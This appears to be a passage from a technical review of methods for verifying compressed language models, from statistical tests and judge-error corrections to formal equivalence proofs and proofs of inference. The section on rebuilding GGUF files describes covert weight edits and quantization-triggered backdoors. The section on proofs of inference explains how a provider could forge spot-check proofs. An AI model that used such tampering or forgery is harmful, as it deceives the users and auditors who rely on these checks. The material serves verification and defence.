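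The training data allowed this because each question came with only one paper. Xu and colleagues prove that on such data, a student that reads the paper and one that has learned a fixed response to each question can match exactly, and so have the same training loss. If each question instead comes with two papers that support different answers, a student that gives the same answer for both can be right at most half the time.

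They therefore trained another student on such pairs and added a second term to the loss:

L_pair = Σ over both papers of max(0, m − s(supported answer) + s(other answer))

Here s is the average log-probability per token of an answer, given the question and the paper, and m is a margin of 0.2. The term is zero only when each paper makes its own answer more probable than the other by at least that margin. Adding this term kept 85% of the gain in original accuracy and recovered 66% of the loss in counterfactual accuracy, although bypass remained higher than before distillation.

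These results concern a different kind of dependence from those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, so the two need not conflict. A student could remember "4.2 points", write steps that defend it, and take its answer from those steps. Cutting the trace short might then change the answer, while editing the paper would not. The students also learned in different ways, since DeepSeek trained the R1 students on text the teacher had written. That difference may matter less, because training on the teacher's traces also raised bypass in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Nobody in these studies measured how much the same student depends on its trace before and after distillation, so the studies don't establish whether distillation changes that dependence.

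### When faithfulness matters

Tests that alter or analyze a trace require the model to write one, but recent frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Faithfulness matters when someone uses a trace to predict what the model will do with a different input. If the reason given in a trace for rejecting a loan applicant is low income, a reader will expect the model to accept a similar applicant who earns more. That prediction may be wrong if the real reason was the applicant's postcode, even if the applicant does have a low income. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations in roughly this way, by having other models use them to predict a model's behavior. The explanations helped on average, but about 7% of those from frontier models and about 15% of those from two small models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

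Faithfulness doesn't matter to someone who only needs a result that a checker has confirmed. If Lean accepts a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is true. The proof is still valid even if the model copied it from a textbook or found it by a process that its trace misdescribes.

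## What checked traces can show about the model

When Lean accepts a proof, it settles one theorem. Someone deciding whether to replace a model with its 4-bit version wants to know about problems that nobody has checked yet. Let V(x, y) mean that the trace y is a valid solution to the problem x. A successful check establishes V(x₀, y₀) for one problem and one trace. To say that the model reasons correctly on a set of problems X is to claim

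V(x, y) for every x in X and every y that the model might write for x

One failed check refutes this claim, but proving it would require every possible trace on every problem to pass, which is rarely possible to check. If a long trace has 50 points at which the program might draw either of two tokens, the model can write about 10¹⁵ different traces for that problem alone.

Many successful tests can also miss a fault. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a small network component that answers questions about chains of statements by repeating the same computation in a loop. When the component could loop until it finished, it was right on all 3,000 random tests. In actual use, the system reads the component's output after fewer loops, and under that limit it gave wrong answers on chains of four or more statements. A formal check that covered every chain length rejected it. More tests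 of the same kind would not have found the fault, because they would also have let the loop finish.

### From 300 successes to a failure rate

Tests can still limit how often the model fails. Suppose each trial draws a problem at random from a stated source and samples one trace, and the chance of failure is p. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

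(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher, a run of 300 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Ten traces for each of 30 AIME problems are not 300 independent trials, because an error in interpreting a problem will probably recur in all ten traces. The bound also doesn't hold if a developer tests ten compressed versions and reports only the one with no failures. The developer has to test that version again on new problems.

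The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over the source of problems, so a model with a 1% failure rate might fail at random or on every problem that involves leap years. Even a 1% rate matters under heavy use, since someone who asks 100 questions has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### Counting what compression broke and rescued

To find out whether compression made a model worse, researchers can give both versions the same problems. Here is an invented result for 1,000 of them:

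| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 750 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 170 |

Accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose a test that uses only the problems on which the models differ. Compression broke b = 50 answers and rescued c = 30. If it had no effect on accuracy, each of these 80 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of at least b breaks is then

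P = Σ from i = b to b + c of C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 50 breaks out of 80 changes, P is just under 2%, which is fairly good evidence of harm. An analyst who treated the two scores as results from separate sets of problems would get about 14% and might dismiss the loss as chance.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a quantized cache and quantized attention. Its accuracy was only 0.79 points lower across several datasets, but P was 0.00002. They also point out that answers can change without any compression. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The same model can therefore produce different text on different hardware. These changes should break about as many answers as they fix, so they don't distort this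 test's result, but a plain count of changed answers would include them.

The models may differ in accuracy even if the test finds no significant loss, because the set of problems may be too small to reveal the difference. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) calculates that with 500 questions and 10% of answers changing, a test will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about 4 points.

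Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, therefore recommends declaring in advance what difference m would be too small to matter, then testing whether the true difference lies within ±m. If the models really are equally accurate and disagree on a share d of problems, an 80% chance of confirming this takes about

n = d · (2.49 / m)²

problems. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.12% of the answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% only with AWQ. With d = 17.66% and m = 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 problems, about twice as many as the GSM8K test set contains.

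Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was practically as good as its original, and none used a margin set beforehand. In 1,707 published comparisons, 145 compressed models had the same score as the original, but 128 of those got a different set of questions right.

The same methods work for traces, where b is the number of problems on which the original model's trace passes a check and the compressed model's trace fails. These counts include the checker's mistakes.

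### Correcting for the checker's errors

Suppose valid traces pass a check with probability s and invalid ones with probability f. If a share v of the model's traces are valid, the pass rate r combines valid traces that pass with invalid traces that slip through:

r = s · v + f · (1 − v)

Solving for v gives

v = (r − f) / (s − f)

If valid traces pass 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%, an overall pass rate of 76% means that (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 80% of the traces are valid. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and estimates the pass rates for correct and incorrect answers from a calibration set with known labels.

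The denominator, s − f, measures how well the checker separates valid traces from invalid ones. The formula divides any error in the pass rate, r, by this difference. When the difference is 0.7, a 7-point error in r becomes a 10-point error in v. When it is 0.1, the same error becomes 70 points.

A worse problem arises if compression changes s or f. Suppose the original model is the one above, with 80% valid traces and a 76% pass rate. In the compressed model, only 70% of traces are valid, and the new errors are harder to detect, so invalid traces pass 50% of the time. Its pass rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 78%. An analyst who applies the original's error rates to this figure would estimate that (0.78 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 83% of traces are valid, an apparent gain of 3 points when the share actually fell by 10.

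The opposite can happen too. If compression keeps the share of valid traces at 80% but makes their wording harder to formalize, valid traces might pass only 80% of the time. The pass rate would then fall to 68%, and the same correction would give 69%, an apparent loss of 11 points even though validity had not changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind in real data. Two language models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The true grades were known, so Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

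| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates made the estimate much worse. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Separate rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the accuracy on hand-labeled answers and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine it, so a poor grader adds less error. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

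Using shared error rates for both models also failed in mathematics, where the grader's performance did not differ significantly between Gemma and Qwen and their true accuracies were nearly equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Gemma and Qwen are unrelated, and a compressed model probably resembles its original more than they resemble each other. Even so, the original and the compressed model need separate error rates, each estimated from enough hand-labeled traces to be precise.

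### Releasing only outputs that pass

A developer who wants reliable answers rather than a measurement of the model can avoid much of this by releasing only outputs that pass the check. If the checker never accepts an invalid trace (f = 0), every released trace is valid, whichever model wrote it and however the developer compressed that model. With s = 0.9, a model whose traces are 80% valid would answer 72% of problems, and a compressed version at 70% would answer 63%. The developer can then decide whether the lower cost of running the compressed model is worth the additional unanswered problems.

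In practice, f = 0 requires both a sound checker and a correct formal statement of the problem. If some invalid traces pass, the quality of the released traces depends on the model again:

share of released traces that are valid = s · v / [s · v + f · (1 − v)]

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, this share is 95% for a model with 80% valid traces and 82% for a model with 50% valid traces.

If the developer retries until a trace passes, the validity of the released trace depends even more on f for hard problems. Suppose the model's traces for one problem are valid only 1% of the time. With f = 0, the developer would need about 111 attempts on average, but the released trace would be valid. With f = 0.2, a trace would pass after about five attempts, but it would have only a 4% chance of being valid.

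A language model used as a checker is especially likely to fail on hard problems. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one model question another about its answer and then accept or reject that answer. The paper measures how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the rejected ones, and claims no formal guarantee. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, that difference nearly disappeared and the verdicts were close to chance.

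Released traces are also a poor sample for judging the model. They overrepresent problems that are easy for the model and kinds of reasoning the checker can handle, so their accuracy can stay high while the model gets worse on everything else.

### Models that prove their answers

A model may know the right answer and still fail to produce anything a checker can confirm. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to do both. Their self-proving model gives an answer y to a question x and then exchanges messages with a verifier, a fixed program that people have written and analyzed. The verifier must have two properties:

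- **Completeness:** some prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- **Soundness:** for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with probability greater than a small number ε.

Soundness holds for every prover, including those that know the verifier's code and have unlimited computing power, but the model's own success rate is an average over questions. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on questions drawn from a stated distribution. Such a model must answer correctly with probability at least β − ε, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most ε.

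They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 12 and 18 it is 6, and the model can prove this by supplying the coefficients −1 and 1:

6 = (−1) · 12 + 1 · 18

The verifier checks the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides the equation's right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. No wrong answer has such a proof, so ε is zero here.

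Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was almost always right but could not prove more than a third of its answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded proofs the verifier accepted, helped but was slow. Training on the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients, worked best. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so it had not simply learned to copy those steps.

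Quantizing one of these models might reduce the number of answers it can prove, but the verifier still could not accept a wrong one. However, each task needs its own verifier, and the training method produces a separate model for each task. Some tasks also lack suitable proofs: a medical diagnosis has nothing comparable to the short, easily checked proofs available for divisors.

### Rebuilding a quantized file

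Someone who checks every output doesn't need to know which network wrote it. But a failure rate or paired test result applies only to the network the researchers tested, which may not be the one in use. A provider could test a model at 16 bits and serve it at 4, or a user could download a 4-bit file that someone has altered.

Many people who run models on their own computers download quantized files in the GGUF format, often from someone other than the original developer. A digital signature shows who published the file, but not that it came from the original weights. A third party can check that by repeating the quantization and confirming that the result matches the published file bit for bit.

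*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed for such a rebuild. In 148 cases, the weights and calibration data were available, and only a full record of the software and settings was missing.

They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the better-documented repositories. The published information was enough for only one. The others required one or both of two missing details:

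- **The precision of each part.** A file labeled as 4-bit keeps some parts at higher precision, and the label does not specify which.
- **A compiler setting.** Some processors can combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The quantizer tries several step sizes for each block of weights, and this tiny difference can change which one it picks.

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM processor. A match also required the publisher's own calibration statistics. When Liu and Tsai recalculated these for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and the new statistics changed 141 of the file's 335 blocks of numbers.

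In the main test, turning off the combined operation made the quantized files identical on the two kinds of processor. In the one model measured, it raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, a difference that could be due to chance. The verifier's main work is downloading the full-precision weights and repeating the quantization.

An approximate match is not enough. Liu and Tsai made a few edits to a 1.5-billion-weight model, each small enough to pass for a rounding difference, and it then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact match rules out such edits, but it shows only that the quantization was done correctly. An attacker can prepare a full-precision model that misbehaves only once someone quantizes it, and an honest rebuild would reproduce that behavior. A match also doesn't show that the model reasons as well as it did before quantization.

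### Proving which network produced an output

A user who gets answers over the internet has no file to rebuild. In principle, the provider can supply a proof of inference, a cryptographic proof that a particular network produced a particular output. Proving the whole computation is very expensive, so Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, prove a random sample of it:

1. The provider registers the model's weights.
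2. It runs the model and divides the computation into chunks, roughly two for each layer.
3. It commits to the numbers that pass between chunks, so that it can't change them later.
4. A random draw selects some of the chunks.
5. The provider proves that those chunks are correct, along with the first and last, which connect the computation to the question and the answer.

For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong divided the computation into 163 chunks and proved five of them: the first, the last, and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to verify, and the verifier did not need the weights. Running the model in the required number format took at least 13 hours by their figures, even though the prompt and answer together were limited to eight tokens.

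If one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, this proof has a 1.9% (3/161) chance of including it. The chance that k independent audits catch the same fault is 1 − (1 − 3/161)ᵏ, which reaches 95% after 160 audits. The same calculation gives the bound from 300 trials. On the much smaller TinyLlama, proving all 47 chunks took 1,256 seconds, while proving the two ends and five random chunks took 277 seconds and had an 11% chance of including a single bad chunk.

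The random draw must come from outside the provider, and only after the provider has committed. If the provider can calculate the draw from its own commitments, it can keep changing a false value until the sample misses it. On GPT-2, each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong also used test cryptographic parameters. Whoever generated these could exploit them to forge proofs, so a real service would need a secure setup.

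Even a complete proof would establish only that the registered network produced the output, not that the reasoning in it is valid. The registered network also differs from the one developers normally test. The proof system needs whole-number arithmetic, so Lim and Yong convert the model to a fixed-point version, which is itself a kind of quantization. For TinyLlama, this version and the floating-point original chose the same next token at only about 85% of positions in a standard text. Developers would therefore have to repeat their reasoning tests on the fixed-point version before relying on the results.

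## Proving properties of the network itself

A proof of inference can show which network produced an output, but not how that network behaves on untested inputs. Establishing that with certainty requires reasoning from the weights. For a compressed network, the natural claim to prove is that it behaves like the original.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Let f be the original network, g the compressed one, and X a region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels each differ from a given image by at most a fixed amount. Researchers mostly use two definitions:

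- **ε-equivalence:** ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, so the outputs always agree within a tolerance ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** f and g give their highest score to the same option for every x in X.

Two networks can have close scores without having the same top choice, and vice versa. If f scores two options 0.51 and 0.49 and g scores them 0.49 and 0.51, the scores differ by only 0.02, but the top choice changes. If f scores them 10 and 0 and g scores them 5 and 0, the top choice is the same even though one score differs by 5. For language models, Top-1 equivalence means that both models have the same top choice for the next token after every text in X.

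*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs z. Once we fix which neurons are on, both networks are linear functions, which are easy to compare, but two networks with 300 neurons each have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons.

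An input on which the outputs differ by ε or more is easy to check once found, so the search for one is in NP. To show that this search is among the hardest problems in NP, the proof starts from a problem already known to be that hard, which is deciding whether any input can make a given network's output meet certain linear conditions. Let f be that network, and let g be the same network with extra neurons that change the output by at least ε exactly when the conditions hold. Any method that finds differences between f and g then also solves the known problem. Finding a difference is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do either in polynomial time for every pair of networks. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved that Top-1 equivalence is just as hard.

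These results concern the worst case. A compressed network is often an easier case because its weights are close to the original's.

### Bounding the difference between two small networks

Most verification tools push a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculate a range that is sure to contain every possible output. This is called bound propagation. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output, and a compressed version with three altered weights:

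original: h₁ = ReLU(0.6x), h₂ = ReLU(−0.4x), output = h₁ + h₂

compressed: h₁′ = ReLU(0.5x), h₂′ = ReLU(−0.5x), output = h₁′ + 0.8h₂′

The last column tracks the original's value minus the compressed network's.

| | Original | Compressed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 before ReLU | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Neuron 1 after ReLU | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
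| Neuron 2 before ReLU | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Neuron 2 after ReLU | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Output | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 0.3 |

A tool that bounds each network separately knows only that one output lies between 0 and 1.0 and the other between 0 and 0.9, so the difference could be anything from −0.9 to 1.0. Tracking the difference gives a much narrower range. Before the ReLU, both neurons differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size, and applying ReLU to two numbers never moves them further apart. In the output layer, the difference has two sources, the one carried over from the neurons and the change in the output weight:

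w·h − w′·h′ = w·(h − h′) + (w − w′)·h′

For neuron 2 this is 1 · (−0.1 to 0.1) + 0.2 · (0 to 0.5), or −0.1 to 0.2. Adding neuron 1's −0.1 to 0.1 gives −0.2 to 0.3, which proves ε-equivalence for any ε above 0.3.

The true difference is 0 to 0.1. The calculated range is wider because the calculation includes cases where both neurons reach their extremes for the same x, although in each network at least one of them is off for any given x. A tool can reduce this error by splitting the inputs. For x between 0 and 1, neuron 2 is off in both networks, and the calculated range is 0 to 0.1. For x between −1 and 0, the calculated range is −0.1 to 0.1.

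A zonotope reduces the error further by storing each value as a formula of the inputs instead of a range. When x is negative, the original network outputs −0.4x and the compressed network outputs 0.8 · 0.5 · (−x), which is also −0.4x, so the formulas cancel and the difference is zero. Differential zonotopes, the method in VeryDiff, combine such formulas with tracking the difference between the two networks. In a worked example with two identical networks, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) obtains a difference of zero this way, while bounding the networks separately gives a nonzero bound.

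Bound propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, but incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true one if the range it calculates is too wide. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) therefore pairs it with an attack that searches for inputs that break the claim. The true limit lies between the largest region the tool can certify and the smallest region in which the attack succeeds, so the gap between them shows how loose the proof might be.

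### Searching for a safe quantization

A verifier can also guide the choice of precision. CEG4N, which Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CEG4N*, repeats two steps:

1. A search program looks for the fewest bits per layer that preserve the top choice on a list of test inputs.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the top choice also stays the same throughout a region around each of several chosen samples. If it finds an exception, it adds that input to the list, and the search starts again.

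The method succeeded on five networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. These needed 5 to 14 bits per layer. It also succeeded on three tiny classifiers, one of flowers and two of wheat grains, with 2 to 4 bits per layer. On two small networks that recognize handwritten digits, it finished when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could vary but ran out of time when all could. Every completed run passed the verifier on the first attempt, so the experiments never tested whether learning from exceptions works.

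The guarantee covers only the regions around the chosen samples, usually one per class. The quantized networks could still lose accuracy outside those regions. The flower classifier's test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 83.3% after quantization, although the verifier had proved that the quantized version kept the original's top choice in every region checked.

### VeryDiff and pruned particle classifiers

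Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff to track differences between networks. One of its tests came from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where classifiers of particle jets may have to run on custom chips under strict time limits, so smaller networks are useful. The networks had 16 inputs, five classes and between 40 and 160 hidden neurons. The researchers pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained the rest.

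They did not try to prove plain Top-1 equivalence for these networks. Pruning almost always changes some answers, and tracking the difference actually slowed down proofs of Top-1 equivalence in their other tests. When the original is almost undecided between two classes, even a tiny difference could reverse the choice, so a bound on the difference is little help. They asked instead whether the pruned network always makes the same choice when the original's confidence in its top class is at least δ. In that case, the original's top score z₁ exceeds every other score zⱼ by a minimum gap:

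z₁ − zⱼ ≥ ln( δ / (1 − δ) )

At 90% confidence the gap is 2.2, so pruning can't change the choice unless it shifts the difference between two scores by at least that much.

The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The speedup is for claims that both tools proved.

| Networks | Claim | Claims tested | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speedup |
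|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | ε-equivalence | 306 | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits | ε-equivalence | 701 | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets | Same choice when confident | 1,600 | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The speedup for handwritten digits may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend most of its time on preparation. For the particle classifiers, VeryDiff was far faster but still proved fewer than 5% of the claims. Many of the unproved claims may be false, since pruning changes the networks. Some of the proofs also cover very little, because on three networks both tools could prove the claim only for inputs on which the original network was at least 99.99999% confident.

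Tracking the difference works best when the two networks have the same number of layers and similar weights, so it suits quantized and pruned networks but not the R1 students, which started as separate models. The 2021 method can compare networks with different structures, but the 2021 paper describes the basic version as not scalable, and it had to be sped up before it could be tested. None of the available equivalence tools fully accounts for rounding on real computers.

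### Rounding inside the network

When developers quantize activations as well as weights, the network rounds numbers as it runs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends zonotopes to this case. Rounding x to the nearest whole number gives a result between x − ½ and x + ½, and the network clips values outside the permitted range. Bounding both operations as one step adds less error than bounding them separately.

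They tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks against QEBVerif, an earlier tool for quantized networks. For the two smallest input regions, the more precise version of their method gave error bounds 70% to 85% narrower on average, in 65% to 80% less time, but QEBVerif's bounds were narrower for larger regions. The simpler version was nearly 300 times faster on average. So in November 2026, research on provable quantization error still used networks with a few hundred neurons.

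A proof also applies to only one set of weights. Changing the calibration data creates a new network, and in a controlled comparison by Singh, a different calibration sample could reverse which of GPTQ and AWQ scored higher in 5 of 8 cases. To avoid starting each proof from scratch, *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the combinations of on and off neurons that the original network's proof has already ruled out. These combinations carried over well to quantized networks, apparently because quantization leaves most neurons on or off as before, but pruning made the search require more computation.

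### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which add operations that the methods above don't cover. An attention layer multiplies together values the network has just computed, and these products are not linear even when every neuron's on-or-off state is known. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products and the softmax function as the main difficulties. Softmax uses exponentials and a division to turn attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Most transformers also use layer normalization, which divides by a measure of how spread out the activations are.

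Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact solution to one part of the problem. Suppose a verifier knows a range for each attention score and wants the largest possible value of the weighted average

Σ cᵢ · softmax(s)ᵢ

where cᵢ is the number that token i contributes. They proved that the maximum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. With 1,000 tokens, that still leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But after sorting the tokens by cᵢ, the verifier only has to consider setting the scores above some cutoff to their highest values and the rest to their lowest, which leaves about a thousand. No tighter bound is possible from the score ranges alone. Their tests used small image classifiers, on which the method proved more claims than earlier ones.

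Another difficulty is the number of possible texts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. They propose translating a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler model for which many questions have known algorithms. But the translation is approximate, and it requires filling a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length, so the table also grows exponentially with that length. They also give a test of whether two sources of text agree within a tolerance, but it uses samples, so its result is statistical and not a proof.

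### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof about a network may not need to cover every input separately if we know how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then set out to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (roughly 17 million) possible inputs.

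The networks use a simple method. Attention to a number increases by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size, and the network copies the number it attends to most. The researchers used this understanding to write shorter proofs, measuring a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the bound. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
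|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify how attention depends on the numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplify attention further | about 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. It works because if one of these networks finds the maximum in every sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and one other number from the input, it also finds the maximum in the full input. The even shorter proofs guarantee much less, although the networks' actual accuracy is 99.9%.

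Part of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network depends on numbers x and y, and another on y and z. A quick proof adds the worst value of each part, even if those values require different y's. Separating the average effect of y from the second part avoids most of this error. Without this step, the guarantee in the third row would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

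Gross and colleagues consider accumulated unexplained error the main obstacle to larger proofs. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is usually around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 1.0 unless it shows why they don't all have the same sign. In these networks, a simple approximation of how attention compares two numbers had only a small error. When the researchers approximated each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound grew by orders of magnitude and the accuracy guarantee became useless. The total-variation bound on long traces is weak for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that future work may have to rely on arguments about typical errors instead of proofs.

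### Extending compact proofs

Later work applied the idea to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. The paper's own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined the layers of ordinary neurons that Gross and colleagues had left out. It found that these layers approximately calculate an integral, which makes it possible to bound their behavior without running them on every input.

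All these proofs required someone to study a network and write the argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in every layer as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the error of this description through the network. If layer l can enlarge a difference by at most a factor Kₗ, then

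error after layer l ≤ Kₗ · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

An initial error might grow 1,024-fold if each of ten layers could double it. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 60%, while describing the activations almost as well. The resulting description is easier to reason about but still not accurate enough for a proof about the whole model.

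### Building a circuit that a solver can check

The goal of *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, first released in May 2026) is narrower: to prove claims about one small task inside a language model. The task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. The model has 144 attention heads and is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Somani first looked for a small set of components, called a circuit, that already did the task. A circuit with 17 connections chose correctly on 511 of 512 new prompts, but a proof requires the correct choice on every prompt. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that got every new prompt right used all 144 attention heads.

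Somani then changed the model to make a proof possible, replacing softmax with a function built from straight-line pieces, using similarly simple neurons and removing layer normalization. Removing the normalization barely affected the model's ability to predict text. Somani also replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to choose which earlier token to read. Somani calls this verified distillation. Unlike ordinary distillation, it puts a program inside the model instead of training a separate student.

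After installing the programs, Somani froze all other weights and trained only the parts that carry information into and out of the program heads. If someone switches off those heads, the model behaves exactly as it did before this training, so the training can't have created a new way around them. The final circuit needed only one of the programs and had three connections. A solver proved four properties on 1,280 listed prompts:

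1. The circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program.
2. Changing irrelevant text does not change the choice.
3. Removing any of the three connections changes the choice on some prompts.
4. Small changes to the circuit's final internal numbers do not change the choice.

For the fourth property, let m be the gap between the scores of the two quotation marks, and let u and v be the weights that produce those scores. Changing every internal number by at most ε can reduce the gap by at most ε · Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|, so the choice of quotation mark cannot change if m is larger than that. For ε = 0.01, m was larger on every prompt. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would establish the first property, but not the fourth, which covers infinitely many possible changes.

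Somani separates the results into three groups:

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | The four properties of the three-connection circuit on the 1,280 prompts; that training created no new route around the programs |
| Only measured | How well the model predicts text; how the full model performs with parts switched off; how closely the exact calculation matches the running model; results on new prompts |
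| Not claimed | That the unmodified model contains this circuit; that the circuit is right on other prompts; the bracket task at this scale; anything about the full vocabulary or the whole model |

Before installing any programs, Somani switched off the two heads they would replace, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The model therefore has another way to reach the answer, which the proof does not cover. The solver also found a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails.

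### What blocks a proof about a reasoning model

Size is the most obvious obstacle. The largest network in VeryDiff's tests has about 3 million weights, and the smallest R1 student has 500 times as many. That student is also a transformer with many layers, so errors in the bounds have more opportunities to grow.

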